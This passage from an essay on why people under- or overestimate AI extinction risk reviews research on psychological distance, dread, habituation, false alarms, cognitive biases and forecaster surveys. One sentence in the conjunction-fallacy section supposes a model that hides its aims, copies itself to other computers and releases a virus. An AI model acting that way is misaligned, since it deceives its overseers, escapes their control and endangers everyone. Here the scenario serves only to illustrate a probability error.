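These experiments lasted from minutes to a week, so they are weak evidence about dangers that may be decades away. Harris quoted a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an alien civilization sends a message that it will arrive in 50 years. Harris expected people to feel more urgency about the aliens than they do about AI. If he is right, people can worry about a danger that is 50 years away. But the aliens have said when they will arrive, while experts disagree about whether and when dangerous AI will exist.

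Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. According to construal-level theory, people think about remote events more abstractly. Guests think of a wedding next year as a celebration of a couple's love, but the day before it they think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. Similarly, human extinction that feels remote might seem like an interesting idea rather than something that would happen to particular people.

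The theory had support from many experiments, but it did badly in a large test. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They measured whether people thought about actions in terms of their purpose, which is more abstract, or their steps.

| Kind of distance | Original effect | Effect in the 2026 test |
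|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | New experiment | 0.03 |
| Relation to oneself | New experiment | −0.27, or 0.006 after a correction |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means distance made people think more abstractly. The negative result for relation to oneself disappeared when the researchers corrected for some answers sounding more pleasant than others.

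*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, blames inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of creating distance. Its reanalysis and new study both found an effect of distance in time. The dispute is about abstract thinking, though, and Calderon and colleagues did not measure fear. Distance could make people less afraid without making their thoughts more abstract, as the experiments with shocks suggest.

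People may also feel closer to a risk without wanting to do much more about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people went through a personalized AI simulation of a long-term risk, to science funding in one and to satellite cybersecurity in the other. The simulations made the risks feel closer than an expert's written description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with the written description, they shifted policy attitudes by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding but by 0.54 for satellites.

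Many participants in the satellite experiment said the simulation showed them how much of an ordinary day depended on satellites, such as payments and navigation. This may be why the simulation was more persuasive. A simulation of a future AI catastrophe could reveal that kind of dependence only if people already relied on the systems that would cause it.

### Jokes, curiosity and killer robots

The psychologist Peter McGraw and his colleagues have proposed that people find something funny when it seems wrong or threatening but also harmless. Their experiments suggest that distance helps make a tragedy funny, while a small mishap is funnier up close. If the same is true of AI, people who laugh about it ending the world probably don't feel threatened at that moment. Harris made a similar claim, but this one applies only to amusement.

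Harris's own audience is poor evidence that a warning about AI can feel exciting. The transcript marks laughter seven times, each time after a joke, such as one about Justin Bieber becoming president. It marks none when he said that people annihilate ants that get in their way.

The excitement may also come from morbid curiosity, an interest in dangerous or unpleasant things. People read about murderers and slow down to look at car accidents, and some psychologists think this helps them learn about threats from a safe distance. A person who is morbidly curious about AI is interested because it seems dangerous, so if Harris's listeners enjoyed the talk for this reason, they had noticed the danger.

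Harris put some of the blame on science fiction, and most people have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) describes a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Viewers can enjoy a robot uprising on screen because they know it isn't real, and they may carry some of that enjoyment over to a genuine warning.

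But stories about AI don't generally seem to leave people more excited than worried. Cave and colleagues asked people in Britain about eight common AI stories, and a strong majority of the stories drew more concern than excitement. This is more direct evidence against Harris's claim than any experiment with taxis or electric shocks could provide for it. It is not decisive, because people might tell a researcher that a story concerns them and still enjoy it as a film.

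Fiction can also cause fear that affects real decisions. In another version of Welch's experiment, some students first watched two minutes of Stanley Kubrick's horror film *The Shining*. They rated their fear of telling a joke to the class at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.1 among those who hadn't seen the clip. Only 6% of them agreed to tell one, while 33% of the others did. The experiment had only 62 students, and the film had nothing to do with telling jokes. Still, the clip seems to have made students more cautious even though they knew it was fiction.

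Films may matter more by giving people a scenario that is easy to dismiss. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes critics who attack the plots of films when they mean to attack the hypothesis that AI could become far more capable than people. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent AI sends robots to gun people down. Harris called armies of malicious robots a caricature and worried instead about highly competent machines whose goals differ slightly from ours. Showing that the film is silly doesn't answer that worry. However, only 2.9% of those who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction dismissed the idea as science fiction, so few people admit to reasoning this way.

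*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments of speakers who are split on whether people fear AI too little or too much. Six argued that people don't grasp the danger viscerally, while two argued that fiction has taught people to fear AI.

### Reading one headline

Suppose a newspaper reported Evan Hubinger's September 2026 warning under the headline "Anthropic scientist puts odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%." A reader who has just received useful advice from a chatbot may think the danger is smaller than Hubinger does. If AI is like nuclear power in this respect, the effect is probably modest. Going by the average in Efendic's experiment, someone who would have rated the risk at 7 out of 10 might rate it at 6.4 after reading about benefits, and would still consider it serious.

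The headline gives a number but doesn't describe anyone dying, so a reader who tries to imagine what it means may think of a film or of nothing in particular. Raising the estimate from 10% to 20% would double the expected number of deaths without giving the reader anything more to picture. A report that described a family running out of food after losing control of the systems they depended on might be more frightening, even if it gave a lower probability.

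A warning of an AI catastrophe "within a decade" gives readers no specific moment to dread. People waiting for an electric shock knew how many minutes they had left, and Welch's students knew when they would have to stand up in class. Without a known date, fear might stay low for years even if the danger were getting closer.

Someone who sends a friend an alarming article about AI with a joke about *The Terminator* may find the warning ridiculous, or may be joking because it made them uneasy. Their friend can't tell which from the message alone. It is just as hard to tell how an audience feels about a warning when they seem to be enjoying the talk.

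### Interest that leads to concern

Harris's inference also fails if people can be interested in a danger and afraid of it at the same time, as people who watch horror films seem to be. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, a study of eight countries, is named after four common reactions to AI, and a person could have all four.

Interest may even make people take the risk more seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which began with a talk on the subject followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if AI develops unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. People who had known less about the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Afterward, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

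People who go to an evening event about AI risk are presumably interested in it, and their interest evidently did not stop them from becoming more convinced. But they chose to attend, and no comparison group heard a different talk. They also started from a median of 50%, far above the 15% that Rethink Priorities found among US adults. Agreeing in a lecture hall that something should be a priority is easier than ranking it above the cost of living, and the survey can't show whether anyone's concern lasted.

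Harris's own behavior complicates his argument. He couldn't feel the fear he thought the danger deserved, yet he prepared a talk about it and called for something like a Manhattan Project on AI safety. He admitted he had no solution "apart from recommending that more of us think about it." People think more about subjects they enjoy, so enjoying warnings about AI may help them do that.

The Harvard survey and the experiments on shocks, taxis and jokes did not measure whether enjoying a warning about AI makes people less afraid. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts about AI risk in either a plain report or an entertaining one with robots and film references. They would ask how interested, amused and frightened people felt, then check some weeks later who had read more, donated or contacted a politician. Harris would have good evidence for his claim if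 the entertaining version made people less afraid and less likely to act. If they were less afraid but just as likely to act, their lack of fear would matter much less than he supposed.

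## How novelty and repetition change perceived risk

People who enjoy hearing that AI could destroy the world may be enjoying the novelty of the idea. But research from the 1970s and 1980s suggests that novelty makes people more worried about a danger, not less. People rated hazards as riskier when they were new, poorly understood, dreaded and hard to control. Advanced AI fits that description well. The evidence is much stronger for dread than for newness, though, and either effect may fade as people get used to a technology.

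### Dread matters more than newness

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some of them scored each one for its risk of death, giving the safest a 10, anything that seemed twice as risky a 20, and so on. Everyone then rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales: how new the risk is, how much people dread it, whether they take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how well scientists understand it, how well the people exposed understand it, how soon it kills, whether it kills many people at once, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

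Averaging the answers gives nine numbers for each hazard, but some of them overlap. People who think scientists understand a risk poorly usually think those exposed to it do too. Factor analysis, a statistical method, combines scales that rise and fall together into a few scores. In 1978, two scores captured about 80% of the variation. Psychologists now call them dread risk and unknown risk. Dreaded hazards are catastrophic and often fatal, and later studies also linked dread to uncontrollability. Unknown hazards are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power stood far apart from the other hazards on both scores.

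Newness by itself had almost nothing to do with how risky the hazards seemed. Its correlation with perceived risk in 1978 was 0.05, compared with 0.64 for dread, according to Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?* They repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Some of their results show why newness is a poor guide:

| Hazard | Perceived risk (safest = 10) | Newness (1 = new, 7 = old) | Dread (1 = calm, 7 = dread) |
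|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 5.74 | 4.36 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 3.73 | 5.28 |
| Smoking | 56 | 5.84 | 2.69 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 4.07 | 3.67 |
| Food coloring | 17 | 4.07 | 2.06 |

People thought food coloring was about as new as pesticides and much newer than handguns, yet they rated it among the safest items on the list.

There is also some evidence that newer hazards seem riskier. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analyzed all nine scales together, a hazard rated one point newer scored 14.4 points higher for risk. But a hazard also scored 17.3 points higher if the people exposed to it understood it one point better. New hazards are usually the least understood, so these two effects largely cancel out. With only 30 hazards, it is also hard to separate newness from poor understanding, because the two nearly always occur together. When the researchers instead used the combined scores for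 dread and the unknown, hazards with more dread seemed riskier, and hazards with more of the unknown seemed less risky by about the same amount.

### What 35 years did to nuclear power

The 2013 survey also offers a rough test of what happens when hazards stop being new. The average newness rating of the 30 hazards moved from 4.41 to 5.33, toward the "old" end of the scale, while average dread barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.84. Nuclear power fell to tenth place on unknown risk but still had the highest dread rating, and respondents rated only handguns as riskier. People still dreaded nuclear power after it had become familiar, although the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents had given them new reasons to.

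People were more willing to accept risks in 2013 than in 1978. In 1978, they judged that a hazard should be safer half the time. By 2013 they did so only 26% of the time, and 66% of the time they judged the current level of risk acceptable. The link between how risky a hazard seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be had also weakened. In 1978 the correlations were 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups. In 2013 they were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. People rated handguns the riskiest hazard, yet on average they said handguns needed to be barely any safer.

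If AI followed this path, people would still call it dangerous but ask for less to be done about it, much like the gap between belief and priority in The Argument's poll. But many of the 30 hazards had become less deadly by 2013, which is a good reason to accept them. The two groups of participants were also small and quite different, since the first came from an environmentally minded organization in Oregon.

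### Where AI falls

The largest recent set of ratings covers 1,004 hazards, including AI. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) found that some traits from the unknown group, such as newness, were at least as closely tied to the main dread score in this set as to the second score. They concluded that a two-factor model may be too simple. *Public health crisis as a stress test* raises a similar doubt about the model, because Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for them didn't always separate into dread and the unknown.

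*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* applied this tradition to AI and found that academic AI experts saw lower risks than the public did. Researchers had found a similar gap over nuclear power decades earlier.

But a single rating for "artificial intelligence" may combine very different risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe chooses to do so, can stop at any time and faces little risk of death. The risk from an AI system that escaped human control would be involuntary, uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone, which puts it near the extreme on most of the nine scales. Few people think first of human survival when AI comes up, so ratings of AI in general probably understate how much they dread extinction when they do think about it.

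### Getting used to the technology and to the warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A person who moves next to a railway line soon sleeps through the trains. Responses fade faster when the stimulus is mild, and they tend to return after a break or when the stimulus changes. A headline about extinction is a mild stimulus for most readers, so a long series of similar headlines would probably lose much of its effect.

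People can also come to like things by seeing them often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people invented words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times each, and people preferred the ones they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments found that the effect was reliable but modest. If using a chatbot every day makes people like AI more, the affect heuristic should make AI seem safer. However, both effects are fairly small, and Zajonc's words and faces meant nothing to people beforehand, so there is less reason to expect the same for something they already fear.

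Repeating a warning can also make it more convincing. Lynn Hasher and her colleagues found in 1977 that people were more inclined to believe a statement if they had heard it before, whether or not it was true. A tenth headline about AI and extinction might therefore be both less frightening and more believable than the first.

Studies of AI users partly support the idea that familiarity is calming. *Between AI fear and digital agency* surveyed 1,800 people about generative AI, mainly about its power to spread misinformation. Heavier social media users and more tech-savvy people saw less risk, while people unfamiliar with the technology were more afraid. The study's partial explanation is "digital habituation." But an earlier study by Oppenlaender and colleagues, described in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater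 risks, while those who had used it tended to recognize its benefits. Knowing about a technology and being comfortable with it may therefore have opposite effects. Neither result shows that using AI changed anyone's mind, since people who fear AI may avoid using it.

In the small Harvard audience studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people less familiar with the argument were more likely to raise their estimate of the risk. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs, and the group's average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs.

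Before the event, people who knew the argument well gave about the same risk estimates as those who had barely heard it. Earlier exposure therefore doesn't seem to have made them complacent, at least among people willing to spend an evening on the subject. Those who knew the argument well had probably already taken most of it into account, so the talk had little to add.

### When the predicted disaster doesn't come

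Warnings can also lose force when the threatened harm doesn't occur. Breznitz studied threats that he later withdrew and found that after one false alarm, people reacted with less fear to the next threat.

Tornado warnings are the best-studied example outside the laboratory, because about three in four in the United States are false alarms. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, even after adjusting for other differences between the storms and places. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher.

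Results from surveys of residents are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. But residents' impressions of how often warnings were false didn't match the actual rates, so it's unclear how the false alarms affected them. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and found no link between a county's false alarm rate and whether people protected themselves. But people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

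Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are more reliable than people's reports of their own behavior. Their method can't show why more people died, though, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that the adjustments missed. False alarms probably do some harm, but they clearly don't make everyone ignore the next warning. People in tornado country have also seen or heard of warnings that came true, which can't happen with warnings of human extinction because nobody would survive.

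False alarms about AI are also harder to identify. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over concerns about misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Someone who remembers this could reasonably give less weight to a similar warning about a similar model. But Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade will not have been proven wrong if people are still alive in 2027, or even in 2036, because a 10% risk usually doesn't come true. It is a mistake to treat every uneventful year as a failed prediction, although warnings that no event could count against would also deserve suspicion.

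### Did people stop thinking about extinction?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, the open letter calling for a pause that spring and the UK summit that autumn. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues see this as evidence that the public responds more to harms it can relate to.

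The search data don't show habituation, which requires a strong response that later fades, because searches for "AI extinction" never rose much. Searches are also a poor measure of concern, since Pew's measure of concern about AI jumped during the months when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Worried people may have searched for other phrases, such as "is AI dangerous", or read the news without searching at all. If the figures are scaled to a peak, as Google Trends figures are, "near zero" may mean only that a later spike was much bigger.

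By early 2026 some people thought the subject had faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode from March, recounts how AI's best-known pioneers once traveled the world warning of extinction. Then people began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and "we just stopped talking about the end of the world." The episode's description gives no figures to support this. Its guest, Nate Soares, had spoken to about 180 people at the Harvard event less than two weeks earlier.

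The polls give the claim limited support. In YouGov's polling, concern about AI ending the human race had dropped by late 2024 but mostly recovered by June 2025, before the podcast came out. Hubinger's warning in September 2026 reached a huge audience, even though his odds were not new. Habituation could explain the renewed attention, since responses tend to return when the stimulus changes, and this warning came from inside a leading AI company. But its source also made the warning new evidence, which gave people good reason to notice it.

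Daily use doesn't seem to have calmed the public overall. Concern rose in the months when many people first tried ChatGPT, and it hasn't fallen back as AI has become part of everyday life. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether distrust would fade as the novelty wore off, surveying about 1,600 Americans in February 2024 and 1,700 a year later. Overall views of AI scientists did not change significantly. On a five-point scale where higher scores are more favorable, AI scientists scored lowest on avoiding unintended consequences, at 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025. The largest change was in the score for whether AI science benefited respondents personally, which rose from 3.15 to 3.34.

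People may therefore be finding AI more useful without trusting it more. But one year is a short time for novelty to wear off, and these questions were about scientists rather than extinction. National figures could also have stayed steady because regular use reassured some people while bad news alarmed others. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow the same people, starting before they first used AI.

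### When novelty raises concern and when it lowers it

Novelty is most likely to raise concern when people already dread a hazard, cannot avoid it and feel unable to control it. In a 1987 paper, Slovic gave the example of a train wreck that kills many people but causes little public alarm because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor, can cause far more alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come. Novelty raises much less concern about something that seems mild and useful, such as a food coloring or a chatbot that plans parties.

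As the novelty wears off, concern is most likely to fall if people have lived with the thing they fear for a long time without incident. Using a chatbot every day provides little evidence about whether people could control a far more capable system, but those who think of the two as the same technology may still find daily use reassuring. Others may see today's chatbots as early versions of the dangerous system and become more worried with each improvement they notice.

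## How people judge the probability of an event with no precedent

Airlines can estimate the risk of a crash by counting past crashes. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so people estimate its probability from other things, such as events they remember, trends they extend into the future, or numbers they have read. Psychologists have studied the errors that each of these causes. The errors can make a danger look either more or less likely than it is, so listing the biases isn't enough to show whether people underestimate the risk from AI.

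### Floods that nobody has seen

Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most said the first, because it is easier to think of words like "rope" than words like "park," but R is more common in third place. They were using the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage affects which examples people think of. Yudkowsky describes a 1979 study in which Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers. People's errors about how common each cause of death was correlated strongly with the papers' selective reporting, at 0.85 and 0.89.

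People who judge a risk by the examples they remember can underestimate it when they remember none. Many people on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidized and costs far less than the damage it would cover on average. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that they can't imagine floods that have never happened, and that the worst recent flood sets an upper limit on the losses they worry about. Dams and levees can add to the problem by stopping the small, frequent floods, so that people take fewer precautions and the rare flood that gets through does enough damage to raise the average yearly loss.

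Professionals with plenty of data can make a similar mistake. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two Nobel laureates, relied on a model based on past markets. According to that model, the conditions of 1998 had almost no chance of occurring, and when they did occur, the fund began losing $100 million a day.

Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. Its absence from the past is also poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to remember it. But engineers can estimate the size of a rare flood from rainfall and river records, so a resident who ignores their estimate makes an error that others can check. Nobody has records like that for AI. Many things have never happened because they are nearly impossible, so the lack of a precedent is not in itself a reason to raise an estimate.

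### A trend that looks slow at first

Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one minute, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. After three years, that length has doubled six times, to 64 minutes. Someone who extends this gain of about an hour in a straight line expects the system to do tasks of about two hours after six years. But six more doublings bring the length to 4,096 minutes, or about 68 hours.

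Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to continue series of numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives one such series, an index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026, which many people find hard to believe.

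If a series grows by a factor of *e*ᵇ at each step, people continue it as if the factor were about *e*^(β*b*), where β is typically below 0.2. In the example, *b* is 1, so the index multiplies by about 2.7 each year. A person with a β of 0.2 would multiply by only 1.22 each year and expect about 400 in 1980. Showing people more of the series doesn't help, according to a follow-up study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

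Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, and some forecasts look consistent with that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when three groups expected AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. AI could manage 1.5-hour tasks at the time, and the public expected it to manage 3-hour tasks by the end of 2026. The public therefore expected the task length to double within the year, then less than triple over the next ten years.

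They may have thought that progress would slow down, as exponential growth always does eventually. The experts also expected a slowdown, but a milder one. Someone who underestimates growth will also be wrong mainly about *when* powerful AI arrives, and could still think it will be extremely dangerous.

### Personal luck and personal control

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 life events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Psychologists call this optimism bias. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that some of it may be a statistical artifact, because a few people with a very high risk of a disease can raise the average so much that most people really are below it.

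Weinstein found that people tend to think they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortune. A person can believe, for example, that AI will take other people's jobs but not their own. This result is weak evidence about how people judge the risk of human extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. Optimism about extinction would have to take another form, such as trusting that humanity will survive because it always has.

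People also overestimate their influence over chance events. Ellen Langer called this the illusion of control in 1975, after an experiment in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others took the one the seller handed them. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

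Someone who can close a chatbot whenever they like controls that conversation, and may feel that AI in general is under control, even though closing the window doesn't affect how a company trains its next model. The buyers in Langer's lottery were certainly mistaken about their control, because they had no influence on the outcome. It is less clear whether people who expect engineers to stay in charge of AI are mistaken, because there is disagreement about how much control developers have and will keep.

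### From "not yet" to "no need to worry"

Some of the people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement said that AI wasn't a threat yet. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that there is no need to worry now. That conclusion depends on several further premises that people rarely state:

- Weaker AI systems will cause visible harm before a dangerous one exists.
- Governments and companies will respond to that harm.
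- They will have enough time left to develop safeguards that work.
- Work on safeguards will be much more useful later, when people know what the dangerous systems look like.

If the first three are true, waiting is safe, and if the fourth is also true, waiting is probably the better choice.

Exponential growth makes the third premise harder to satisfy. Suppose safeguards take five years to develop and AI's abilities, on some measure, double every year. Five years before AI becomes dangerous, it will be at one thirty-second of the dangerous level, or about 3%, so it will look harmless when work on safeguards has to begin. Anyone who waits until AI reaches half the dangerous level will have one year left to develop them.

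Some well-informed people accept the second premise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. People can therefore reasonably conclude "not yet", but they show a bias when they base that conclusion only on AI's present limits.

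### Films and headlines as remembered examples

There is no historical example of AI destroying humanity, but many films depict it. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people who have just watched a film about killer robots may see AI as more dangerous, while a film that shows AI in a good light could have the opposite effect. Viewers know the robots are fictional but can still recall them easily, and people using the availability heuristic judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind.

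Headlines can have the same effect. Evan Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 was one person's opinion, but a reader who saw it on several news sites and again in friends' posts might remember it as a series of warnings. Editors also prefer dramatic deaths, as in the newspapers Combs and Slovic studied. In the earlier research on causes of death, people thought homicide was more common than diabetes or stomach cancer, when the reverse was true. Stories of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots may likewise make such deaths seem more common than they are, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge.

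Extinction from AI has never happened, but it often appears in films and the news. The availability heuristic, judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, could therefore raise or lower people's estimates. Using it to explain why people underestimate the risk requires evidence that the lack of precedent affects their estimates more than films and news coverage do.

### Stories that sound more likely than they are

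Adding detail to a story can make it more believable even though every detail makes it less probable. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although the suspension on its own must be at least as likely. People made the same error, called the conjunction fallacy, when they judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

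People can judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, even when money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colors came up when they rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red instead of red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one, which must therefore come up at least as often. In another study, business students about to visit Bangkok would pay an average of $7.44 for terrorism insurance covering the whole trip, $13.90 for the flights there and back, and $17.19 for the flight home alone.

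Scenarios of AI disaster are often detailed. For example, a company trains a model, and the model hides its aims, copies itself to other computers, gets hold of a laboratory, and releases a virus. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33% chance, but each step may make the story easier to picture.

People also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Seven independent dangers of 10% each give a 52% chance that at least one occurs. Yudkowsky points out that humanity could go extinct in many ways, so refuting one scenario doesn't rule out the others. Reassurances can also be too detailed. "We'll be fine because companies will test their models, regulators will catch what they miss, and the models will want to help us" is less likely to hold than it sounds if safety requires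 all three.

Much of the argument about AI is over what would have to happen for it to kill everyone. Skeptics tend to think many separate things would have to go wrong, while those who are worried tend to think many things would have to go right for people to stay in control of systems more capable than themselves.

### The pull of a quoted number

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen, such as the one on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. Someone who has never thought about extinction and then hears Hubinger's "more than 10%" may start from that number and settle on 5%. If they had first heard one in a million, they might never have considered 5%. Hubinger's estimate, unlike the wheel's number, is based on some knowledge of AI, so moving toward it isn't necessarily a mistake.

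How people are asked for a number may matter even more. As part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance of various disasters by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. A follow-up asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X," after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the first AI estimate.

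Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, or the percentage format may have raised them, since people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%. Either way, most of these graduates can't have had a firm probability in mind. They may have believed something like "possible but very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. An answer of 2% is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes.

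### When fear makes the odds irrelevant

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term probability neglect in 2002 for the tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and give little thought to how likely it is. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either one in 100,000 or one in a million. They would pay more to remove the larger risk, but far less than ten times as much. In the electric shock experiment in *Risk as Feelings*, responses varied even less with probability.

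Neglecting probability can be deadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. Someone badly frightened by the prospect of an AI catastrophe might similarly support giving up a valuable medical use of AI to remove a tiny risk. People seem most likely to neglect probability when they dread the outcome, as they do with extinction.

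Probability neglect affects people's behavior more than it affects their estimates. A frightened person could estimate the risk at 1% and act as if it were 50%. They might also see little point in a policy that cut the risk from 20% to 10%, because the outcome they picture would still be possible.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

A forecasting tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or related subjects. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

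AI researchers gave somewhat higher figures in a 2023 survey, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, when asked about humanity's extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Rethink Priorities (2024) notes that in its own earlier research, the most common answer among the US public was about 1%, although the median was around 15%.

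| Who | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| US public, Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 15% |
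| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date given | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The public doesn't look complacent about extinction in this table, but it looks more optimistic than experts and superforecasters about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. If forecasters are the standard, Americans may be overestimating the risk of extinction and underestimating the risk of smaller disasters, although these figures come from different samples.

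Warnings of "catastrophe" can mean much less than extinction. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the panel counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

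### What the disagreement among forecasters means for the public

An estimate of 1% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is too low by a factor of three if the tournament's AI experts are right, and too high by a factor of nearly three if the superforecasters are. By Jones's formula, the experts' figure would justify seven or eight times as much spending on safety as the superforecasters' figure. The public's 15% is well above both. Anyone who says the public's estimate is too low therefore has to argue that both groups' estimates are also too low, as Hubinger's estimate would imply, or that people don't really believe the 15%.

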